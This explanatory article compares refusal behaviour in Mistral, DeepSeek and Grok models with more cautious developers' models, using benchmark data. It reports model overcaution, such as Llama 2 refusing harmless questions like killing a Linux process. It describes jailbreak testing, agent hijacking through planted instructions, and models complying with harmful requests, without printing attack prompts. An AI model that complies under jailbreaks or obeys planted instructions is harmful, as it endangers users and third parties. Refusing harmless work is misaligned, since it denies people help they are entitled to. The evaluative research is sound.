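# Models that rarely refuse: Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok compared with more cautious developers

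## What a low-refusal model is and how refusal errors are measured

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply that declines a request or deflects it without doing what the user asked. These models usually refuse to write a phishing email, and they occasionally refuse to answer a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen program. A low-refusal model is a language model that its developer markets as less restrictive, or that refuses far less often in tests than other models of its time.

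The models marketed as outspoken are not always the ones that refuse least in tests. A company can advertise an outspoken chatbot and still train it to refuse requests for bomb recipes, while another company says nothing on the subject and releases a model that answers nearly everything. The main low-refusal families are Mistral, from France; DeepSeek, from China; and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A smaller one is Hermes, a series in which the American group Nous Research retrains other developers' models. Grok and Hermes are included because of their marketing and DeepSeek because of its test results, while Mistral could be included for either reason. These models are usually compared with those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

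Counting refusals does not show whether a low-refusal model is dangerous. A model that refuses 5% of a mixed batch of requests may have refused exactly the dangerous ones, or refused more or less at random. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to know which requests deserved a refusal and where in the system the refusals come from.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and this training doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues report in *XSTest* (2023), a study of false refusals, that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe requests helpfully and OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

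Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a recent method. xAI first fine-tunes the model on sample replies that reason through the refusal policy, the developer's written rule for which requests the model must decline. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many requests and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. This stage includes both harmful and harmless requests. If training rewarded the model only for declining harmful requests, the model could decline every request without losing any reward.

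This kind of training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues suspect that many of these false refusals come from overfitting to vocabulary. If "killing" appears in the safety data mostly in violent contexts, the model may learn to refuse prompts that contain the word, including questions about killing time in an airport. They could not check this because the developers of the models they tested had not published the training data.

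A developer can also write the refusal policy into the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed safety text that precedes every conversation with this programming model. The text instructs the model not to answer queries that show clear intent to engage in any of twelve kinds of activity, from child sexual exploitation to ransomware. A business that uses the model can add its own system message after that text. xAI trains the model to rank the safety policy above the business's message, and the business's message above the user's.

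How much a model refuses depends partly on how its policy is worded. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets a "basic refusal policy" under which models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that could severely harm others. This policy allows a question about how a poison works if there is no sign of intent to harm anyone, though a policy that listed poisons as a forbidden topic might well block it. A model can therefore refuse little either because its developer trained it carelessly or because it correctly follows a narrow refusal policy.

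System prompts are a crude way to control refusals, at least on older models. Röttger and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 250 harmless questions with its original safety system prompt, and the model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The model fully complied with none of 200 unsafe questions in either condition, so on this test the prompt made it much less helpful and almost no safer. Meta later removed the prompt.

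The last layer is an input filter, a separate classifier that reads the request and can block it before the model answers. xAI's filters for Grok Code Fast 1 cover narrow classes of request, including technical questions relevant to making biological and chemical weapons. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls filters system-level defences because they leave the model unchanged, and counts training and system prompts as model-level defences. According to *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, a system-level block returns an error message or nothing, whereas a model that refuses writes something like "Sorry, I cannot".

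### Why the access path matters

The safeguards active during a test depend on the access path, which is how the tester reaches the model. Testers can use the consumer app, the developer's API (the interface through which other software calls the model), a third-party host, or a copy of the weights on their own machine. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists refusal examples in training, a fixed safety text in the API, and input filters. All of these apply in tests through xAI's API, so a tester cannot easily tell which one caused a given refusal.

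Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain. A downloaded model keeps the refusal behavior it learned in training, but it doesn't include the developer's system prompt or filters, which stay on the developer's servers. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away.

Hosts fall somewhere in between. On the *Grok 4* (2025) page of its catalogue of hosted models, Microsoft tells customers to add both safety messages and Microsoft's own content filter, so two customers may be running the same model with different protections. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 hosts in their sample offered DeepSeek's V3/R1 models, and they list "safety wrappers" among the things that vary between hosts. They measured prices, speed and compatibility but not refusals, so their study does not show how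 much refusal rates vary between hosts.

Developers' own reports can also mix access paths. The safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results for DeepSeek's model with and without the external risk control system used in its official service, but for other companies' models it gives only the combined results of model and filters. The DeepSeek results without risk control are the right ones for anyone planning to download the weights, but they aren't directly comparable with the other companies' results, which include filters.

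*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test on biological research questions, counts a filter's block as a refusal. It treats the large differences it finds between companies as differences between access paths and makes no claim about what the weights alone would do. This suits a laboratory choosing a supplier, because its work stops whether the filter or the model refuses, but it is less useful for finding out what a model has learned.

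### The two error rates

A refusing system can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

Many papers call the false refusal rate "over-refusal". *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines it as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability of an unsafe output given a toxic prompt. Some replies to toxic prompts are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a model asked to argue that some group is inferior may reply with a rebuttal. Al Hasan and Biswas label such replies "safe compliance" and do not count them as failures, but a test that only checks for refusals would count them. The harmful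 compliance rate equals one minus the refusal rate on harmful requests only if every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer, which the example below assumes.

One model beats another outright if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. The models that no other tested model beats in this way form the frontier. Youden's J, a statistic that *RefusalBench* uses to rank models, squeezes both rates into one number:

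$$J = \text{refusal rate on harmful requests} - \text{refusal rate on harmless requests}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0, because neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to three invented models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance rate | False refusal rate | J |
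|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 40% | 2% | 0.58 |
| C | 95 | 3 | 5% | 3% | 0.92 |

C makes fewer errors of both kinds than A. A answers fewer harmful requests than B but refuses more harmless ones, so neither is better on both measures. C scores well above B on J and answers 35 fewer harmful requests, but it refuses 3 harmless requests out of 100 to B's 2. Strictly, then, the frontier consists of B and C, although chance could easily produce the one-request difference that keeps B on it.

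Choosing between A and B requires judging how bad each kind of error is. Let one harmful answer count as much as $w$ false refusals. A's errors then add up to $10w + 20$ and B's to $40w + 2$, so A is preferable when $30w > 18$, or $w > 0.6$. B is preferable only if a harmful answer matters a good deal less than a false refusal, and few people would say it does. C is preferable to B once $w$ exceeds 1/35, or about 0.03.

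But the test has as many harmful requests as harmless ones, and real traffic does not look like that. If a share $p$ of real requests is harmful, A is preferable to B only when

$$w > 0.6 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The threshold is 5.4 when one request in ten is harmful, 59.4 when one in a hundred is, and about 600 when one in a thousand is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A answers 10 harmful requests and refuses 1,980 harmless ones, while B answers 40 and refuses 198. A therefore prevents 30 harmful answers but adds 1,782 false refusals, or 59.4 for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It clearly is for instructions that could help someone make a nerve agent, and clearly isn't for an insulting limerick. C remains a good choice at all three rates. With one harmful request in a hundred, it does better than B once $w$ exceeds about 2.8.

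Ranking models by J gives equal weight to the two error rates. If one request in a hundred is harmful, this treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 false refusals. People who weigh these errors differently may reasonably disagree with the ranking.

J also depends on which harmful requests the tester picks, so a J value means little unless the reader knows what those requests were. Weidener and colleagues calculate it twice, once with research questions about dangerous pathogens and toxins that closely resemble harmless questions, and once with 15 requests written so that any sensible model should refuse them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.13 on the first set and 0.92 on the second.

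### The benchmarks

XSTest measures false refusals with 250 short questions that sound dangerous but are safe, such as where to buy a can of coke. Its 200 unsafe counterparts roughly measure harmful compliance, though Röttger and colleagues warn that they are not a full safety test. Newer models score so well on XSTest that it no longer does much to distinguish good models from very good ones. AIMS's *XSTest* page, from a Stanford group, covers 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated.

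*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) also measures false refusals, on a far larger scale. It contains 80,000 harmless prompts, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests. Three other models voted out any that still looked harmful. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. A subset of about 1,000 hard prompts contains only requests that several leading models had refused, so refusal rates on it are far higher than an ordinary user would see. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote still would be. A model that refused only these would be correct each time, but its refusals would be counted as false.

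HarmBench measures harmful compliance. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and reports the share of attempts to elicit them that succeed. These attempts typically use jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures the same error in models that act through tools such as web search and email. It contains 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, and scores how much of each task the model completes as well as whether it refuses. It also includes harmless versions of the tasks, mainly to check that a model is competent enough to do them. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests in both benchmarks, so their results need to be read alongside a false refusal rate.

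Measured refusal rates also depend on who or what labels the replies. Human annotators found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully or partly refused 59.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases put the figure at 48.4%, and GPT-4, acting as a judge model (a language model that labels other models' replies), put it at 36%. The phrase search also counted one sympathetic answer as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. Judge models have improved since, but the two that Al Hasan and Biswas used still differed substantially on harmful compliance, though they agreed closely on false refusals. Comparing harmful compliance rates across studies therefore calls for more caution than comparing false refusal rates.

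## Mistral: models released with little refusal training

Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023, and that September the company released its first language model, Mistral 7B. The model has about 7 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card, but on Mistral's benchmarks it outperformed a version of Llama 2 nearly twice its size. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless questions. Mistral's chat model hardly ever refused them, and it also answered most harmful ones.

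### The release of Mistral 7B

Mistral first distributed the weights as a torrent, a file that users copy from one another's computers without a central server. Nobody can withdraw such a file while anyone is still sharing it, as 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* pointed out at the time. The company also chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the model for any purpose.

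The release included a base model, which only continues text, and a chat version called Mistral 7B Instruct. In its release note, *Mistral 7B* (2023), Mistral AI described the chat version as a quick demonstration, trained on public instruction datasets without proprietary data. The company wrote that the model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that it hoped to work with the community on guardrails.

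Mistral added that warning only after the release. An archived copy of the page showed 404 Media that the warning appeared after Paul Röttger, the lead researcher on XSTest, posted examples of the model's answers on Twitter. Röttger and colleagues report that they shared the model's unsafe replies with the Mistral team, which shortly afterwards added the warning and created a version with a safety prompt.

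Röttger's examples came from a list of 178 questions and answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model explained how to kill a spouse and listed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It refused some requests, but not very consistently. It declined to explain how to beat one's wife and suggested a therapist, but it gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. Mistral has not explained where these refusals came from. The most likely source is the public instruction data, since the company used nothing else for the chat training.

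Röttger's complaint, in comments to 404 Media, was narrower than the article's headline. He objected that Mistral had neither published a safety evaluation nor mentioned safety, even though it presented the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a central design goal. He said that if the company wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go faster, praised the lack of restrictions that others criticised.

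Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, defended the decision at a conference about a week later. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that the best way to ensure safety is to build a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it on what it may and may not answer. Mensch treats the lack of refusals as a design principle, whereas the release note reads more like an apology for an unfinished demonstration. Both accounts may be true, but only Mensch's commits Mistral to releasing future models the same way.

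### The optional safety prompt

Mistral first instructed the model with a system prompt of four short sentences. In it, Mistral tells the model to be useful, careful and truthful, and to "avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". The prompt doesn't list forbidden topics or explain how to treat a borderline request, so what the model refuses depends on how it interprets these general words.

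In *Mistral 7B*, the company's technical paper, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the prompt on 175 unsafe questions, and the model declined all of them. They also found that the prompt made ordinary answers slightly worse, though less so than the one Meta had written for Llama 2. On MT-Bench, which scores chat replies out of 10, the model scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Meta's.

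The paper gives only one example on false refusals. Asked how to kill a Linux process, Mistral's model explained the command with its safety prompt on, while Llama 2, with its own prompt, refused because harming processes is unethical. One well-chosen question can't establish a false refusal rate, and XSTest's results were less favorable to Mistral. Röttger and colleagues tested the same Mistral model with and without the safety prompt, and counted a reply as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with answering.

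| Model | Harmless: refused fully | Harmless: refused partly | Harmful: refused fully | Harmful: refused partly | Harmful: answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

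Without the prompt, Mistral's model fully or partly refused only four of the 250 harmless questions and fully answered 128 of the 200 harmful ones. With the prompt, it fully answered only seven of the harmful questions but fully or partly refused 47 of the harmless ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful and these rates hold in real use, the prompt is worthwhile for anyone who considers a harmful answer more than about 28 times as bad as a false refusal. It would probably suit a bank's customer service department but might not suit a novelist.

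GPT-4 did better than the prompted Mistral model on both kinds of question, so Mistral was not on the frontier even with the prompt. Whether it did better than Llama 2 depends on whether partial refusals count as refusals. If they do, Youden's J is 0.78 for Mistral with the prompt and 0.70 for Llama 2 without one. If only full refusals count, Mistral's score stays at 0.78 and Llama 2's rises to 0.84.

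The prompt also worked unevenly. With it on, the model refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but readily argued for discrimination against trans and disabled people. The other harmful requests it still answered in full were about theft and fraud. Its false refusals were mostly in a few kinds of question, especially those about fiction and games. For instance, it refused to help a film director blow up a fake hospital.

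Mistral's refusals are also hard to count automatically. A search for stock refusal phrases found refusals in only 7.5% of the unprompted model's replies to harmful questions, while human annotators found full or partial refusals in 36%. A study that relies on such a search will overstate how often the model complied. When GPT-4 was the judge, it refused to classify 11 of Mistral's replies because their content was so extreme, and Röttger and colleagues counted those as harmful answers.

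### From a prompt to a separate filter

Mistral kept the same approach for its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023. It trained the chat version partly by direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two sample replies. This method can teach refusals, but Mistral used it to make the model follow instructions carefully. The company warned in *Mixtral of experts* (2023) that without a safety prompt "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". It suggested that customers who needed strong moderation could use such a prompt or do further preference training themselves. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* still warns that the model has no moderation mechanisms.

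Customers of Mistral's API could turn on the safety prompt with the `safe_prompt` setting. Mistral AI's documentation page for the setting, *Safe Prompt*, repeats the finding that the models declined every adversarial question in the company's test set. The company now marks the setting as deprecated and recommends filters instead.

Mistral began moving towards filters in November 2024, when it opened a moderation service to its customers. The service is a separate language model that sorts text into categories such as violence, self-harm and hate. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the same service already moderated Le Chat, the company's consumer chatbot, so the app had a filter that the downloaded weights lacked.

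Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes the current version, in which a business attaches "custom guardrails" to its requests or to an agent it has built. The business picks from 11 categories and sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each. If a message scores too high in any category, the service blocks it. A business can switch a category off by setting its threshold to 1.

These guardrails filter only inputs, so they cannot catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. A business that wants to check answers too has to send them to the moderation service. The categories cover tailored medical, legal and financial advice as well as dangerous requests. A pharmacy's chatbot would be useless if it blocked every message in the health category, so the false refusal rate depends heavily on how each customer sets the filter. Mistral's launch figures for the moderation service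 measure how well it ranks messages across all possible thresholds, so they don't show how many harmless messages a particular threshold would block.

In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a filter that anyone can download. *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes a classifier with 3 billion parameters. The operator writes a policy as a yes-or-no question in plain language, such as whether a text promotes violence. The classifier returns a score between no and yes, and the operator chooses the cut-off. Someone running an open-weight model at home can use the filter as easily as a company can, but has to choose to install it.

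### Later models

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of later Mistral weights with similar models. It tests Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a later revision of the original small model, alongside chat models of similar size from Meta, Google and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct consist of plainly harmful requests, while OKTest, like the safe half of XSTest, measures false refusals. The table converts the paper's results into error rates and counts partial refusals of harmless questions as refusals.

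| Model | Harmful answered, AdvBench | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% | 78% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 4% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% | 4% | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 25% | 7% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, retrained by Kim and Kim | 6% | 8% | 17% | 15% |

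Mistral's model answered far more harmful requests than Qwen but was little or no better at answering harmless questions. On XSTest, it answered over 50 percentage points more of the harmful requests and refused only 3 points fewer of the harmless questions. On OKTest, it refused more harmless questions than Qwen. The harmful requests are blunt and the models are small, but the gap in how many they answered is far too large for chance to explain.

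The last row of the table shows that a small amount of training can change this. Kim and Kim trained Mistral's base model on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 replies to harmful requests. In the version shown, those replies explain what is wrong with each request and leave out the usual "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The resulting model answered 6% to 8% of harmful requests. It refused about as many harmless questions as the official model on OKTest, but its refusal rate on XSTest was 13 percentage points higher.

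The wording of the training replies mattered a great deal. When Kim and Kim trained the same base model on replies that opened with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, it answered at most 1% of the harmful requests but refused about half of the harmless ones. Their tests of general ability compare the retrained versions only with one another, so it isn't clear how much ordinary usefulness a retrained model would lose relative to Mistral's official model. Still, the official model's size and base model can't explain its very high rate of compliance with harmful requests.

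Evidence on Mistral's larger models is more limited. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares older and newer models from four developers, reports that Pixtral Large, a Mistral model that reads images as well as text, refused slightly less often than the smaller Pixtral 12B. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less than their predecessors, and by a wider margin, but Claude models still refused the most in both rounds. The study's harm scale puts refusals in its lowest category, which favours models that refuse a lot.

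In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security services, published much more alarming figures on the same two Pixtral models. It reported that they were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. The testers used adversarial prompts, and Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* gives their number as 500.

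Ratios like these are hard to interpret without the rival model's failure rate. A model that is 60 times worse fails in 6% of attempts if the rival fails in 0.1%, but in 60% if the rival fails in 1%. Enkrypt AI also has a commercial interest in finding that models need more protection. But the direction of its result fits the other evidence, and for requests of this kind, no plausible benefit to harmless users would justify even a 6% failure rate.

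The newer Mistral Large 3 also rarely refuses by default. Weidener and colleagues found that it refused 0.6% of their biological research prompts, although one other framing of the same prompts raised that to 35.6%.

### Who should set the limits

Mensch argues for leaving moderation to customers by comparing a language model to a programming language. People can write malware in a programming language, but nobody expects its inventors to prevent that. In the same way, Mensch told Sifted, whoever makes an application is responsible for distributing the AI system safely. On this view, Mistral's duty is to give application makers good tools for limiting the model.

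The argument also has a commercial side. Mistral AI complained in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that customers of closed models must accept the provider's choices, while developers who hold the weights can set their own guardrails and editorial tone. Its later example of a cybersecurity research tool and a mental health platform supports this, because the two need different limits and their operators know far more about their users than Mistral does.

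Mensch concluded from this that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI and not the "engine", just as they ban malware but not the C programming language. He made this argument in November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). The statement opposed rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build applications. Mensch took a similar position on military uses in May 2026, when, as Space War reported, he promised "total sovereignty over weapons operation" and said that Mistral's responsibility was to choose whom it works with.

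The comparison with C leaves out the important fact that a chat model, unlike a compiler, can teach someone how to write malware or write it for them. Mistral's results with its first tool also weaken Mensch's claim that the safest method is to train a model to answer everything and instruct it afterwards. On XSTest, the instructed model made more errors of both kinds than GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. GPT-4's much greater capability may explain part of that gap, and Mistral's current filters may well do better than four sentences of instructions.

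Critics of the proposed exemption also disputed the claim that regulation should not target the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* described the argument that no other product is regulated at that level as unconvincing. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made the economic case for regulating the model in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), published on Verfassungsblog two days after the release of Mixtral. He argued that if the developer does nothing, every business that uses the model has to fix the same fault separately. Economists of law generally assign a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which Hacker argued was the developer. He cited an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% of total development costs, even for models somewhat less advanced than the leading ones of the time.

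Hacker also pointed out that users can easily remove the safety layers from a model they have downloaded, sometimes by accident. This weakens the case for requiring refusal training in open models, since a determined criminal would remove it. Hacker proposed going further and prohibiting full open release above a certain level of capability, roughly that of GPT-3.5. Developers would then offer such models only through hosted access, where they could monitor use, whereas Mistral's business at the time depended on releasing them openly.

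Even removable refusals have some value, because many people will never bother to remove them. Mensch's division of labour protects these people only if they use the model through someone else's application. A business that builds a chatbot has customers, a reputation and possibly a legal department, which give it reasons to add a filter. Someone who downloads the weights and types in a question is both user and application maker, and the licence doesn't require them to add any safeguards.

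Mistral also cannot change copies that people already have. The company retired Mistral 7B on 30 March 2025 and named a newer model as its replacement, according to Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral 7B*. The page still lists the original chat weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

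## DeepSeek: models measured as rarely refusing

DeepSeek released its chat model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems, and DeepSeek let anyone download its weights. Outside testers soon reported that R1 would answer almost any harmful request if they worded it the right way.

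DeepSeek had not advertised R1 as a model that rarely refuses. One of Mistral's founders defended his first model's lack of refusals as a design choice, but DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a late stage of training meant to make R1 both more helpful and more harmless. The company warns that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability would make those plans more workable. It rates the safety of the model itself as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when combined with the hosted service's external risk controls. The tests behind this rating include leaderboard scores that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, so people who downloaded R1 in January had to rely on outside testers.

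### Cisco's HarmBench test

Cisco, the American networking company, ran the best-known early test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, which include cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. For each prompt, an automated program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply, and people helped verify the successes. The program succeeded against R1 on all 50 prompts. The assessment cost less than $50.

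SecurityWeek lists the comparison models as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack worked on 26% of prompts against o1 and 36% against Claude, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Futurism reports that it worked on 96% against Llama 3.1. R1 and Llama therefore differed by two prompts out of 50, which could easily be chance. R1's gaps with o1 and Claude are far too large to be chance.

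Cisco counted a success whenever the program found a wording that worked, so the 100% success rate measures how well R1's refusals withstand a persistent attacker, not how often it complies with a plain request. Cisco did not report how it accessed R1, and it did not test harmless requests. It also sells a product for testing and protecting AI applications, and its post recommends that businesses buy third-party protection. Even so, the finding is credible, because DeepSeek's own tests produced a similar result.

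### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk, such as terrorism, privacy violations and academic dishonesty, then translated them into English for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classed each reply as safe, unsafe or a rejection. A safe reply engages with the question and warns about the risks, an unsafe reply breaches ethical or safety standards, and a rejection is an irrelevant stock refusal or a block by a filter. A reply that explains why the model won't help could count as safe, so these rejection rates may be lower than refusal rates in other tests.

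DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 and ran the test again. The table gives *DeepSeek-R1*'s results for both rounds.

| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Rejected, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk controls | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
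| V3, model alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk controls | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

On direct questions, R1 without the hosted service was about as safe as GPT-4o, as DeepSeek claims. With jailbreaks, it gave nearly three times as many unsafe replies as GPT-4o, though filters on GPT-4o's service may account for part of that difference. DeepSeek also writes that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true of the hosted service, which gave unsafe replies to 6.6% of them. The model by itself gave unsafe replies to 28.9%, more than any other model in the comparison.

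Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected even fewer direct questions than R1 but gave fewer than half as many unsafe replies. A model can evidently avoid most harmful answers without stock refusals if it addresses the risk in a relevant reply.

DeepSeek's HarmBench results show the same divide between model and service. R1 scored 35 out of 100 for safety on its own and 89.3 with risk controls, while GPT-4o scored 72.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.3. R1 came much closer to its rivals on the other public benchmarks. DeepSeek took most of the scores for those benchmarks from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. It attributes the low HarmBench score to R1's failure to refuse copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Providing lyrics is much less alarming than providing weapon designs, but R1 also gave unsafe replies to questions about crime, so copyright can't be the whole problem.

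Some of the harmful material was in the visible reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning, R1's HarmBench score rose from 35 to 58. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a safety assessment of R1, likewise warns that a reasoning model's thinking can contain risks absent from its final answer. A business that shows customers only the final answer therefore reduces their exposure to harmful text.

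### How the risk controls work

The hosted service first compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's reply to V3, along with 11 safety standards, and uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the exchange. Most of the standards, such as those on weapons, drugs and online fraud, would be unremarkable anywhere. Others require replies to follow local policies and forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions.

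On direct questions, the controls cut R1's unsafe replies by 16.7 percentage points but raised rejections by 21.7 points, so on balance they blocked about three safe replies for every ten unsafe ones. DeepSeek's test contains only risky questions, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary conversations the service retracts.

DeepSeek's scoring also favours blocking. In a further test of 9,330 questions across 50 languages, a safe reply earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe reply none, so a service that rejected everything would have scored 80%. R1 alone scored 74.2%, and GPT-4o also scored below 80%. With the controls, R1 scored 85.9%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%.

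*DeepSeek-R1* includes the prompt that V3 uses for its reviews, and DeepSeek recommends that businesses build a similar system.

### The CAISI evaluation

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

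NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These ranges don't quite match NIST's figure for R1-0528, but the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is about the same.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to Ticong. It could not have done so with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. It therefore compared DeepSeek models running without external filters to some American models that may have had them. However, the weights of gpt-oss are public. If the American range includes gpt-oss, an open model complied with at most 12% of the requests, and missing filters would explain little of the gap.

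CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. This failure differs from answering a harmful request because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

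The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as dangerous. MeriTalk reported that CAISI called the results preliminary. DeepSeek's own figure of 86% unsafe replies for R1 under jailbreaks is not far from CAISI's 94% for the later version, though the political purpose and preliminary results may be reason not to rely on CAISI's figure alone.

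### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro refuses plain requests for dangerous help much more reliably, but it is no harder to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the model through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but three attacks that required little skill each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain.

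One of the attacks was a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for the earlier V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had either not tried to fix the weakness or not managed to. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. In May 2026, CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.
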